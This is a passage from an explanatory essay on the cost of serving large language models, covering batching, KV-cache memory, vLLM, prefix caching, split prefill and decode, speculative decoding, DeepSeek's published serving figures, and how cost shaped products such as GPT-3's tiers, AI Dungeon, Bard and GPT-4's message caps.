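The exact numbers are optimistic because one microsecond per hop is close to the best possible, and the formula leaves out the fixed time needed to start each exchange. Arranging the chips in a tree instead of a ring would make the delay grow more slowly, but there would still be a best number of chips. Larger models can use more chips. For PaLM, the formula gives 79 H100s and 86 tokens per second. Erdil also derives a rule of thumb that the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of a model's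 size. It fits the best times Erdil takes from Pope and colleagues, which are 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

Measurements on real GPUs show the same turning point. *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026) compares 8 and 64 H100s running one layer of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model for 128 requests. With 64 GPUs, each GPU did an eighth as much arithmetic, but an all-reduce took 6.5 times as long because it crossed between servers, so the feedforward block took 55% longer overall.

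*DeepSpeed Inference* did make good use of 256 GPUs with a different kind of model, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that it served in under 25 milliseconds per token. Such a model uses only some of its parts for each token, and the software could put different parts on different GPUs instead of slicing every layer 256 ways. Together, the GPUs read 128 TB per second from memory, a third of their combined peak.

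### Splitting a model over the internet

*Petals* tested splitting a model across links thousands of times slower than those inside a server. Volunteers each held a few of BLOOM's 70 layers on their own GPUs, which together formed a pipeline that needed only one message per machine for each token. Tensor parallelism would have been too slow, because two all-reduces in every layer would take at least 7 seconds per token if a one-way message took 50 milliseconds.

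The tests used 8-bit weights, which halved the number of GPUs needed. With 16-bit weights, BLOOM would need 44 gaming cards with 8 GB of memory each, compared with 22 at 8 bits. The speeds below are for one user and short texts.

| Hardware for BLOOM | Connection | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 A100s in one server | NVIDIA's internal links | 2.46 |
| 3 A100s in separate servers | 1 gigabit per second, under 5 ms round trip | 1.71 |
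| 3 A100s in separate servers | 100 megabits per second, under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| 3 A100s in separate servers | 100 megabits per second, 100 ms | 1.23 |
| 14 small servers in Europe and North America | The internet | 0.83 |
| 1 GPU with offloading, theoretical best | PCIe | 0.18 |

Cutting the network's bandwidth to a tenth reduced the speed by only 3%, because the messages are small. Raising the round-trip delay to 100 milliseconds reduced it by 26%. Delay slows longer chains more, and with twelve simulated machines instead of three, the same delay cut the speed by more than half.

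Volunteers' machines can also drop out in the middle of a reply, taking part of the KV cache with them. The user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each machine so that a replacement can rebuild the missing cache. The researchers tested this on a smaller BLOOM model, with a 1% chance of failure at each transfer. Starting again after every failure reduced the speed from 17 tokens per second to 0.18, while the recovery method achieved 3.4.

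At 0.83 tokens per second, a 75-word reply takes two minutes. That is slow for a chatbot, but it is more than four times the maximum possible speed of offloading, and it did not require a datacenter.

### How much hardware one copy needed

"Datacenter-scale" therefore described the type of chip and the links accurately but exaggerated the number of chips. At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-3 initially fitted on nine A100s in two servers, and later on five A100s with more memory in a single server. A model with 540 billion parameters needed at least fourteen of the larger-memory A100s, which took two servers. Running such models as fast as possible took dozens of chips. Google's PaLM system used 64, and Erdil estimated about 42 H100s for GPT-3. A popular service could still fill a datacenter, but with many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips.

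## Why serving many users at once makes each token cheaper

A server running GPT-3 has to read 350 GB of weights to write one token for one person. If twenty people are waiting, it can read the weights once and use them to write a token for each person. The read takes no longer, so the cost per token drops to little more than a twentieth of what it was. Engineers have designed much of the serving software since 2022 to handle more requests each time the server reads the weights.

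### The critical batch size

Erdil begins with the simplest case, a dense model on a single device, with texts so short that the KV cache hardly matters. In each decode step, the chip reads the weights and does the arithmetic. It can do both at the same time, so the step lasts as long as the slower of the two:

time per step = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch and C the chip's FLOP per second. Engineers call this kind of estimate a roofline model. Only the arithmetic term contains b. When the batch is small, reading the parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so an extra request adds no time and the cost per token is proportional to 1 ÷ b. Once the batch is large enough that the arithmetic takes longer, each extra request lengthens the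 step for everyone and the cost per token stops falling.

The changeover comes where the two times are equal:

critical batch size = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

The number of parameters cancels out, so the critical batch size is the same for any dense model on a given chip. An 80 GB A100 can do 312 trillion FLOP per second and read about 2,040 GB per second from memory. With two bytes per parameter, the A100's critical batch size is 312,000 ÷ 2,040, or about 150 requests. Erdil's figures for the H100 give about 300, because NVIDIA increased arithmetic speed more than memory bandwidth.

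In this simple case, the critical batch size is also the best one. A smaller batch costs more per token and is no faster. Since a larger one makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token, an operator with more requests should start a second copy of the model. When the model runs on several chips, the best size changes somewhat because the chips exchange more data as the batch grows. Erdil finds that fast services then often do better with a batch below the critical size.

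### GPT-3 on one server

Suppose an operator rents a server with eight 80 GB A100s for $32 an hour, or $4 per chip. Together the chips read 16.3 TB per second, so reading the 350 GB of weights takes 21.5 milliseconds. The chips must do this for every token, so a single user gets at most 47 tokens per second, or about 168,000 an hour. At that rate, a million tokens cost $190.

For every new token, the chips must also read each conversation's cache, which is 9.7 GB at full length. The table includes this reading time.

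| Full-length conversations at once | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 ms | 45 | 45 | $196 |
| 8 | 26 ms | 38 | 305 | $29 |
| 16 | 31 ms | 32 | 517 | $17 |
| 24 | 36 ms | 28 | 673 | $13 |

When a model serves 24 conversations at once, each token costs about a fifteenth of what it does with one. Each user's text arrives more slowly, but still faster than people read.

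Real costs are higher because these calculations leave out communication between chips, software overheads and idle server time. By Erdil's formula, the all-reduces alone would add about 3 milliseconds to each step. Hugging Face's 44 milliseconds per token for BLOOM is twice the ideal time.

These calculations also leave out the time spent processing prompts. Even at the chips' full rated speed, the arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt takes 0.14 seconds, as long as four decode steps in the last row. Prompt tokens are still cheaper than output tokens because prefill uses much more of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Erdil estimates that decode uses about 17% of an H100's arithmetic capacity with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, while prefill probably uses at least 50%. At those rates, a prompt token should cost about a third as much as an output token.

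### Memory runs out first

The arithmetic for 24 tokens takes 3.4 of the 36 milliseconds in a step, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 90% of the time. At the critical batch size of about 150, full-length conversations would need roughly 1.5 TB of cache, but the server has less than 300 GB to spare. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 264 GB left for the cache with a model of the same size on the same kind of server.

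Adding memory would lower the cost, but not below about $5 per million tokens. For each token, the server takes 0.59 milliseconds to read one full-length cache and 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units would be busy less than a quarter of the time no matter how many users there were.

This limit matters more as conversations get longer. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a much smaller cache per token than GPT-3. When a conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, the chips still have to read 36 GB of cache for every token they generate. With H100s at $2 an hour, this reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. Once the chips serve more than about seven such conversations at once, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights.

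### Keeping the batch full

Requests arrive at different times, and their replies differ in length. Early serving software collected several requests, ran them together and waited for the longest reply to finish. If one user needed 20 tokens and another 500, the first user's place in the batch was wasted for 480 steps, even if new requests were waiting.

Orca, a serving system from 2022, updates the batch after every step, a method now known as continuous batching. It removes finished requests immediately and adds new ones in their place, so a new request has to wait only one step if there is enough memory.

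Memory was the next limit on how many users a system could serve at once. Orca and NVIDIA's FasterTransformer kept each conversation's cache in one continuous block of memory. Because the length of a reply isn't known in advance, they reserved enough space for a long one. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in such systems held data for actual tokens.

The vLLM system borrows a method from computer operating systems. It divides the cache into small blocks, each with room for 16 tokens by default, and gives a conversation another block only when it needs one. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records their order. Looking up blocks makes the attention calculation 20% to 26% slower, but the space saved allows much larger batches.

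Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on A100s with models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. They took the lengths of prompts and replies from real ChatGPT conversations and made requests arrive at random times. Orca was not publicly available, so they wrote their own versions of it. At similar latency, vLLM handled 2.7 to 8 times as many requests per second as an Orca version that always reserved memory for the maximum length, and 1.7 to 2.7 times as many as an idealised version that was given the length of every reply in advance. It handled up to 22 times as many as FasterTransformer, which had neither continuous batching nor paged memory.

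The advantage was smaller when the 175-billion-parameter model handled short texts. The 264 GB of cache memory could then hold large batches even when the software used memory wastefully, so arithmetic speed became the limit, as the roofline model predicts.

Good serving software can make a model look more efficient than it is. In *Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models*, Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues compared ten models from 2022. The largest GPT-3 model often had one of the best combinations of speed and ability when they used response times from OpenAI's service, but not when they estimated every model's speed on the same software and type of GPU. They attributed the first result to optimisations in OpenAI's service.

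### Reusing prompts

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. The keys and values for that text are the same each time, so the system can store them and skip that part of prefill. This method, called prefix caching, works only if the shared text starts at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

Prefix caching also saves memory when requests from several users begin with the same text. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) gives an example for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an L4, a small datacenter GPU. At most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens fit in the memory left after loading the weights. If the first 90% of every request is identical and the system stores that part only once, 139 requests fit.

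How much prefix caching speeds up serving depends on the traffic. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it raised the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6,300 to 11,000 tokens per second. In another, 40 queries shared a beginning of about 3,000 tokens, and the average time per query fell by a factor of 5 to 8. Caching added almost nothing when identical prompts were in the same batch, because the software had already shared much of the work.

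Coding agents benefit most from caching. An agent calls the model again after every action, such as running a test, and each call repeats the whole history. *TraceLab* (2026) found that sessions with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex took about 96% of their prompt tokens from the cache. The share fell to 84% for calls that followed a message from a person, because people pause and the system may discard the cache before they reply. In one session, the model had to process the history again after ten minutes of inactivity.

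Other traffic is less repetitive. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that most requests to a production service reused either nearly all of their prompt or very little of it. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied an hour of requests to Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A cache with room for 1,000 blocks of 512 tokens could supply 34% of the blocks in those requests. A cache of 50,000 blocks could supply 55%, and a still larger one barely helped on this sample. Kimi runs on the Mooncake system, which stores its cache in the ordinary memory and solid-state disks of its GPU servers.

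### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode slow each other down when they share a GPU. A long prompt delays replies already in progress, and those replies slow the reading of new prompts. An operator who promises quick responses must leave capacity unused to absorb these delays.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DistServe*, measured the effect with a 13-billion-parameter model, 512-token prompts and 64-token replies. They counted how many requests per second an A100 GPU could handle while meeting its latency targets for 90% of them. A GPU that did both prefill and decode handled 1.6. One that did only prefill handled 5.6, and one that did only decode handled 10. Two GPUs for prefill and one for decode could therefore handle 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU that did both.

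Their full system sends each prompt to one group of GPUs for prefill, then copies the resulting cache to another group for decoding. On 32 A100s, it handled 2.0 to 4.6 times as many chat requests as vLLM while meeting the same latency targets. Copying the cache took less than 0.1% of the total time, even for a model of GPT-3's size.

Some software achieves part of this gain more simply, by cutting long prompts into chunks and running each chunk alongside other users' decode steps, so that nobody waits long. DistServe handled 5.7 times as many code-completion requests as vLLM, but only 1.6 times as many as DeepSpeed-MII, which used chunks. For summarising documents, the figures were 4.3 and 1.8.

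Later studies also support separating prefill from decode in large installations. Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Buzz*, simulated hundreds of thousands of arrangements on NVIDIA hardware. Separation helped most with long prompts, short replies and models of more than 10 billion parameters. The best ratio of prefill to decode GPUs changed with the model and the target speed, and a fixed ratio could lose much of the benefit. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested separation on reasoning models, which write long replies, using one prefill worker and one decode worker, which left little room to adjust the ratio. Performance got worse because the prefill worker was mostly idle while the decode worker could not keep up.

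Mooncake combines separation with prompt reuse. Qin and colleagues replayed real traffic in tests and found that it could handle 75% more requests. They used a stand-in with the structure of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the figure does not directly measure Kimi's own model.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

A service with few users can use its idle arithmetic units for speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias introduced in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would read a short prompt. The software keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, and the large model's results supply one more token. Each pass of the large model therefore yields at least one token, and often several.

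The checking rule keeps the small model from affecting the quality of the text, because each possible text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model gives a guessed token at least as high a probability as the small model did, the software accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in a way that corrects for the small model's bias.

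If the small model guesses k tokens and each has the same chance a of acceptance, the average yield is:

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With five guesses, each with an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass yields 3.7 tokens on average, and the large model reads its weights only once to produce them. It does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token, because the work on rejected guesses is wasted. In tests on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, Leviathan and colleagues measured a speedup of two to three times over standard software.

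Speculative decoding and large batches both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so speculative decoding helps less as batches grow. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several versions of the method in vLLM on H100s. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solving school mathematics problems, the speedup from one version fell from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128.

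Other tests found that speculative decoding slows generation when batches are large enough. In *AgentSpec* (2026), it made a coding agent more than 2.5 times as fast with one request, but slower than normal once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. *JS²* (2026) also found a slowdown as batches grew, and it began at smaller batches on a gaming GPU than on an A100. The batch size at which speculative decoding stops helping depends on the chip, the model and the task.

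Speculative decoding can thus give users faster replies from smaller batches at a similar cost. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, Erdil's model predicts that it raises the speed for each user from 35 to 71 tokens per second, lowers the best batch size from 80 to 26, and increases the cost from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

### DeepSeek's serving figures

Companies rarely publish what it costs them to serve a model, but on 1 March 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published its costs for 24 hours of traffic to its V3 and R1 models. The models ran on servers with eight H800s each, which are versions of the H100 for the Chinese market. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the traffic figures, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reports the costs.

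| Measure | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 608 billion, 56% of them from cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Speed for each user | 20 to 22 tokens per second |
| Prefill, per server | About 73,700 tokens per second, including cached tokens |
| Decode, per server | About 14,800 tokens per second |
| Cost for the day | $87,072, at $2 per GPU per hour |
| Theoretical revenue for the day | $562,027 |

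At the stated speeds, processing the day's prompts would take about 95 servers and generating the output about 131. The total of 226 or 227 matches the average number of servers that DeepSeek reported, so the figures are consistent. At 14,800 tokens per second, a decode server was generating about 700 replies at once. Its output cost about $0.30 per million tokens, or $0.52 including the cost of processing prompts.

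The theoretical profit, with every token billed at R1's price, was 545% of the cost, or about 85% of revenue. Actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. The cost includes only GPU rental at an assumed price, not staff or model development.

DeepSeek needed such large batches partly because V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different tokens use different parts of the model, so a large batch may need almost all the weights. The chips then read nearly as many weights as they would for a dense model of the same total size, but do only about an eighteenth of the arithmetic per token, so the critical batch size is about 18 times as large. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek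 Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, DeepSeek spread the parts across many servers, which allowed much larger batches.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives more recent figures, based on a benchmark rather than a company's live traffic. It estimates the cost of running R1 at different speeds, counting prompt and output tokens together. On H100s, a million tokens cost $1.19 when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and $4.20 at 70. On GB300s, a newer NVIDIA system with 72 linked GPUs, they cost $0.08 and $0.18 at the same speeds. The faster service costs more than twice as much on either system.

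Software still matters with new models and chips. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek V4 barely worked on AMD's chips at first, but engineers made it more than 100 times as fast on them within 26 days of the model's release.

### The value of steady demand

An operator can set a maximum batch size, but the actual size depends on how many people are using the service. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimates it with Little's law, a general rule about queues:

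requests in progress = requests arriving per second × seconds each one takes

On the GPT-3 server described above, a 200-token reply takes about 7 seconds when 24 conversations are running, so keeping 24 in progress requires 3.4 new requests per second, or about 290,000 a day. One person who rented the server and asked for 100 such replies a day would use it for about seven minutes but pay $768 for the full day. Those replies would total 20,000 tokens, at a cost of about $38,000 per million, compared with $13 on the full server.

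A company with 1,000 such employees could fill the server during an eight-hour working day. It would still pay about $38 per million tokens, three times the full-time rate, unless it could stop renting the server at night. A public service can fill more of the idle hours with customers in other time zones, or with discounted work that can wait. It also has more chances to reuse prompts, and enough machines to adjust the balance between prefill and decode.

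The advantage of size stops growing once a provider's servers are all full. Doubling its customers then means doubling its servers, so the cost per token hardly changes. An organisation with enough steady work can get much the same efficiency from its own machines, and someone with a million documents to process can fill a batch alone. But for occasional use of a large model, a shared service is far cheaper. The gap is even wider for models like DeepSeek's, which need hundreds of simultaneous requests per server to reach their lowest cost.

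## Which models were put into service and which cost held back

In June 2020, OpenAI gave other companies access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and receive the output. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights instead. First, selling access would help pay for its research. Second, the models were "very expensive to run", so few organisations except larger companies could have benefited from the weights. Third, OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API, but it could not take back published weights.

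The need for revenue and the fear of misuse better explain why OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private than the expense of running the model, although a customer would have needed about $400,000 of servers to run it at normal speed. A company can both sell access to a model and publish it, as DeepSeek later did with V3 and R1. OpenAI had already worried about malicious use of GPT-2, which fits on a single chip. Safety was also its stated reason for admitting customers gradually. It could not foresee all the consequences of the technology, so it began with a private beta and kept a waiting list until November 2021.

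### Choosing among four sizes

Cost had a clearer effect on which version of GPT-3 people used. TechTalks' *What you should know about developing GPT-3 applications* (2021) describes four versions, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci from least to most capable. Davinci, the full-size model, cost 75 times as much as Ada.

Matt Shumer, whose company OthersideAI sold writing tools, told TechTalks that when he was unsure how hard a task was, he first got the prompt working on Davinci. He then added examples or restructured the prompt until it worked on Curie, and went on to Babbage and Ada if he could. The extra examples added to the cost because OpenAI charged for prompt tokens as well as output. But Curie cost a tenth as much per token, so a prompt could triple in length and still cost less than a third as much as before. According to a Microsoft moderator's answer in *GPT-3 models* (Chris,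 2023), OpenAI's documentation recommended much the same procedure.

Some products used several model sizes at once. Shumer might have Babbage classify a request and then have Davinci write the text. OthersideAI gave its paying users the large models and its free users the small ones. Paul Bellow, who ran a tool that generated material for fantasy games, started with Davinci because he wanted the best quality. He then fine-tuned Curie for the same job on about 4,000 cleaned examples. He noticed no drop in quality, and each query cost 90% less.

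Speed was also a reason to choose a smaller model. *Use GPT-3 incorrectly* describes how a company that sold a search tool for computer code moved from Davinci to Ada and Babbage. The move cut the company's costs by a factor of 40, but its immediate problem was speed, because the language model was one of the slowest parts of each search.

### AI Dungeon's bills

A small company built its whole product, AI Dungeon, on a large model. In this text adventure game, players can type any action they like. According to *2019*, a history of the game, its first big bill was mainly for moving data rather than for inference. The GPT-2 version ran up $50,000 in charges in three days because every new session copied about 5 GB of model files from one server to another, at 30 to 40 cents a time. The developer, Nick Walton, took the game offline and had fans share the files among themselves.

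Inference became the main problem when Walton's company, Latitude, added a version of AI Dungeon based on GPT-3, called Dragon. Latitude launched it for premium users only, and its *Why is the Dragon model only available to Premium users?* explains that Dragon was "extremely expensive to run". In PC Gamer's *This is the most demanding PC game in terms of GPU power* (2022), Walton recalls that Latitude at one point spent almost as much on running its machines as on paying its 16 staff. Latitude used outside AI service providers, so their fees probably made up much of this spending, although PC Gamer treats it as an energy cost.

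By a rough calculation, a subscription could easily lose money. *The GPT-3 Family* lists OpenAI's first prices as $40 to $80 per million tokens, depending on the plan and the amount used. At $60, a turn that sends 1,000 tokens of the story so far costs at least 6 cents, so a player who takes 30 turns a day would cost about $54 a month. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay based on the game as it was in 2021, puts the API costs of very active players at scores of dollars a month and calls the cost of GPT-3 "near-fatal" for Latitude.

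The essay proposes a different game, in which players would choose from a few ready-made actions and the software would store each result and show it to everyone who later made the same choice. The model would run only when someone reached a new part of the story. Latitude later did something similar with pictures, which were too expensive to generate during play. It generated tens of thousands of pictures in advance and matched their captions to players' stories.

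By 2022, Dragon ran on Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21. Cost may have contributed to the switch, but Latitude had also had trouble with OpenAI's mandatory moderation rules, and the new model was as large as GPT-3. Idle machines were another expense. CoreWeave's *AI Dungeon*, the cloud company's account of its own customer, reports that the game's computing costs fell by 76% after it moved to a service that could start extra machines in 45 seconds, which let Latitude keep fewer machines waiting for players. The figure combines lower rental prices with less idle time and does not show how much each contributed.

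### Bard and the cost of a search

Google faced the same problem on a much larger scale. In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) announced Google's chatbot, Bard. Google had shown its LaMDA conversation model two years earlier, but Bard would start with a much smaller, "lightweight" version of it. Pichai, Google's chief executive, explained that the smaller model needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback.

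Pichai later gave caution as another reason. According to The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models*, he compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" and said that Google wanted to learn what people would ask before improving it. Computing cost helps explain which model Google launched, but not why it waited two years. Competition from ChatGPT probably explains the timing better.

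John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in an interview that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, though he expected the cost to fall quickly (The Japan Times, 2023). The same article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called ChatGPT's costs "eye-watering" and put them at a couple of cents or more per conversation.

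Such small amounts add up for a search engine. VOA cites a Morgan Stanley figure of 3.3 trillion Google searches. At 2 cents each, they would cost $66 billion, more than Alphabet's 2022 profit of nearly $60 billion. This overstates the likely cost, because a conversation usually involves more text than a search and Google did not plan to answer every search with a chatbot. Analysts expected several billion dollars of extra costs, or an average of a fraction of a cent per search.

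Some outside experts thought cost was already lowering quality. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said that the models in use "are really not the best models available", according to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT has enormous hidden costs that could throttle AI development*. He thought some of their bias and falsehoods might be avoidable if cost were no object. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google declined to comment, so his view of their choices remains informed opinion.

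### Message caps and a withdrawn model

OpenAI put GPT-4 into service in March 2023 but capped the number of messages even paying users could send. In *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user quoted the launch announcement, in which OpenAI said it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". Another complained that the cap had fallen from 100 messages to 25. OpenAI later set it at 40 messages every three hours. In *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, a respondent, apparently from OpenAI staff, attributed the cap mainly to "compute scarcity".

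A shortage of chips, as distinct from their cost, also limited use. Some users offered to pay for a higher limit, but OpenAI did not have the chips to provide one immediately. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023) reports that in November 2023 the company stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan, because usage had exceeded capacity after new features came out. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces flexible message limit for GPT-4, which not everyone likes* describes a later change that let the cap vary with demand. Some users then reached it after only 10 to 17 requests.

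The caps also limited OpenAI's losses on its heaviest users. Someone who used all 40 messages in every three-hour period would send 9,600 in a month. The subscription cost $20 a month, so OpenAI would receive about a fifth of a cent per message. Few people would send nearly that many, but without a cap an automated program could have sent far more.

Cost played a more direct part in OpenAI's decision to remove GPT-4.5 from its API. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 at $75 per million prompt tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the prices of GPT-4o. It called GPT-4.5 very large and compute-intensive, and warned from the start that it might not keep the model in the API. Altman said the company had run out of GPUs, so subscribers to the $200 plan got the model before those on the $20 plan. In April OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API in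 July. It recommended GPT-4.1 instead, which it said performed as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost. OpenAI also wanted the computing capacity for developing new models.

More recent subscriptions still depend on most people using less than their plans allow. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that SemiAnalysis bought every Anthropic and OpenAI plan and estimated how much a customer could use on each. At API prices, a $200 Claude plan allowed up to $8,000 of use a month, and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000. The companies' own costs are presumably lower, because API prices normally include a margin.

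### The 2021 debate on LessWrong

A 2021 post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI risk, was about whether running costs would hold back AI as a whole, not just single products. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* challenged the assumption that a company with a human-level model could immediately run almost unlimited copies of it cheaply.

In the post's main example, GPT-3 could write 750 words for 6 cents. Using a model with 1,000 times as many parameters, roughly the increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3, would cost $60 for the same text, about as much as a good human writer. To transform the economy quickly, a model would have to be much cheaper or much more capable than people. It would probably also need to run in more copies than there are people (about 8 billion), and someone would first have to build the computers. The poster expected efficiency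 to improve but thought that longer prompts and more thorough ways of choosing words might cancel some of the gain. A later edit softened the conclusion to a warning that inference cost might become a bottleneck.

The poster exaggerated how much hardware GPT-3 needed, claiming that it took hundreds of GPUs just to fit in memory, when nine of the first A100s could hold its weights. The poster also suggested that offloading would make replies too slow for many uses. After a commenter pointed out that loading one layer while running another reduces the delay, the poster withdrew part of the argument and claimed more narrowly that larger models tend to reply more slowly.

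Other replies disputed that cost would keep rising with size. One commenter argued that the best way to get a small, fast model was to build a large, slow one first and use it to train the small one, a method called distillation. The commenter added that GPT-3 customers were already moving finished prompts to the smaller Ada and Babbage models. The poster answered that in research on Google's Switch Transformer, shrinking a model to a fifth of its size had lost most of the larger model's benefit. The commenter replied that the same research had removed 99% of a model and kept about a third of the benefit.

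They also disagreed about sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models. The poster thought these mainly made training cheaper. The commenter thought their main purpose had always been cheaper inference, because a service like Google Translate trains a model occasionally but runs it for billions of users. DeepSeek's low serving costs support the commenter, but the poster was right to worry about the extra parameters, which are why V3 needs such large batches.

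### Why GPT-3's price was 250 times the hardware cost

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied that the post's prices were a poor guide to what the computing really cost. His estimate started from an Amazon server with eight A100s, which cost $11.57 an hour on a three-year reservation:

8 × 624 trillion operations per second ÷ $11.57 = about 430 trillion per second for each $1 an hour

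He took GPT-3 to need about 500 billion operations per word. At 250 words a minute, a typical reading speed, that is 2.1 trillion operations per second:

hardware cost = 2.1 ÷ 430 = about half a cent an hour

At the same speed, 750 words take three minutes. At a price of 6 cents, that comes to $1.20 an hour, about 250 times the hardware cost.

Christiano did not present this as OpenAI's profit margin. He warned that nobody should expect to use the hardware fully, although he thought operators would get reasonably close in the very long run. In an addition to the same comment, he noted that a service like OpenAI's would have to rent machines on demand to be sure of having enough, at about ten times the price per operation. That adjustment alone would reduce the ratio from 250 to 25.

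Using the previous section's numbers for the GPT-3 server narrows the gap further. First, NVIDIA's figure of 624 trillion operations applies only when half of a model's weights are zero in a regular pattern. For a dense model like GPT-3, an A100 is rated at 312 trillion. Second, Amazon's on-demand price for eight A100s was about $32 an hour, less than three times the reserved price, not ten times. Third, the server's arithmetic units are busy only about 9% of the time when it writes replies in 24 full-length conversations. The table applies these changes in turn and compares each resulting cost with GPT-3's price of $60 per million tokens.

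| Assumption | Hardware cost per million tokens | Price ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's estimate, at full speed | $0.24 | 250 |
| Rated speed for a dense model | $0.48 | 125 |
| On-demand rental | $1.33 | 45 |
| Arithmetic units busy 9% of the time | $14 | 4 |

Most of the apparent markup disappears, and the biggest reason is low utilisation. Even a price four times the cost assumes that the server is full day and night. If it were full for only eight hours a day, the cost per token would triple and the price would be less than one and a half times the cost. These costs are for output tokens, though. Prompt tokens are cheaper to process, and OpenAI charged the same price for both, so it would have made more per token on customers who sent long prompts and asked for short replies.

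Another commenter saw the gap as ordinary pricing and expected competition to push prices quickly towards the cost of hardware. Others replied that prices also have to cover training, staff and profit. The poster agreed that Christiano's estimate was probably more realistic and that it made a significant difference to the argument.

### How the predictions turned out

The price of a text did not rise to $60. OpenAI charged 15 cents for 750 words of output from GPT-4.5, two and a half times as much as for GPT-3, and soon replaced it with a cheaper model. Developers found ways to make models much better without making them 1,000 times larger. DeepSeek's V3 has less than four times as many parameters as GPT-3 and uses about a fifth as many as GPT-3 for each token. The replies about smaller models, sparse models and cheaper hardware were therefore mostly right, and Christiano was right that there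 was a great deal of room to improve on the 2021 price.

The prediction about competition is harder to judge. Prices fell steeply, but markups remained. At R1's list price, DeepSeek's revenue would have been about 6.5 times its GPU costs, even though other companies could run the same model. Its actual revenue was much lower.

The poster was right about the supply of chips. Christiano had agreed, writing that if a human-level model suddenly appeared, a hardware shortage would slow its spread for a while. GPT-4 was far from human level, yet OpenAI had to ration it for months and turn away paying customers.

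The poster also guessed that the world would spend more on inference than on training, while another commenter expected the two to be of similar size. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives a reason to expect roughly equal spending. Developers can improve results by spending more on either, so it rarely makes sense to spend nearly everything on one. Erdil observed that inference costs have caught up with training costs and sometimes passed them, which fits both guesses.

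Reasoning models raised costs in a way that the debate only touched on, because they write many more tokens for each answer. A model that generates 20,000 hidden tokens before a 1,000-token reply needs 21 times as many decode passes as a model that writes the reply immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that token use has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen, which has made subscriptions more expensive to provide.

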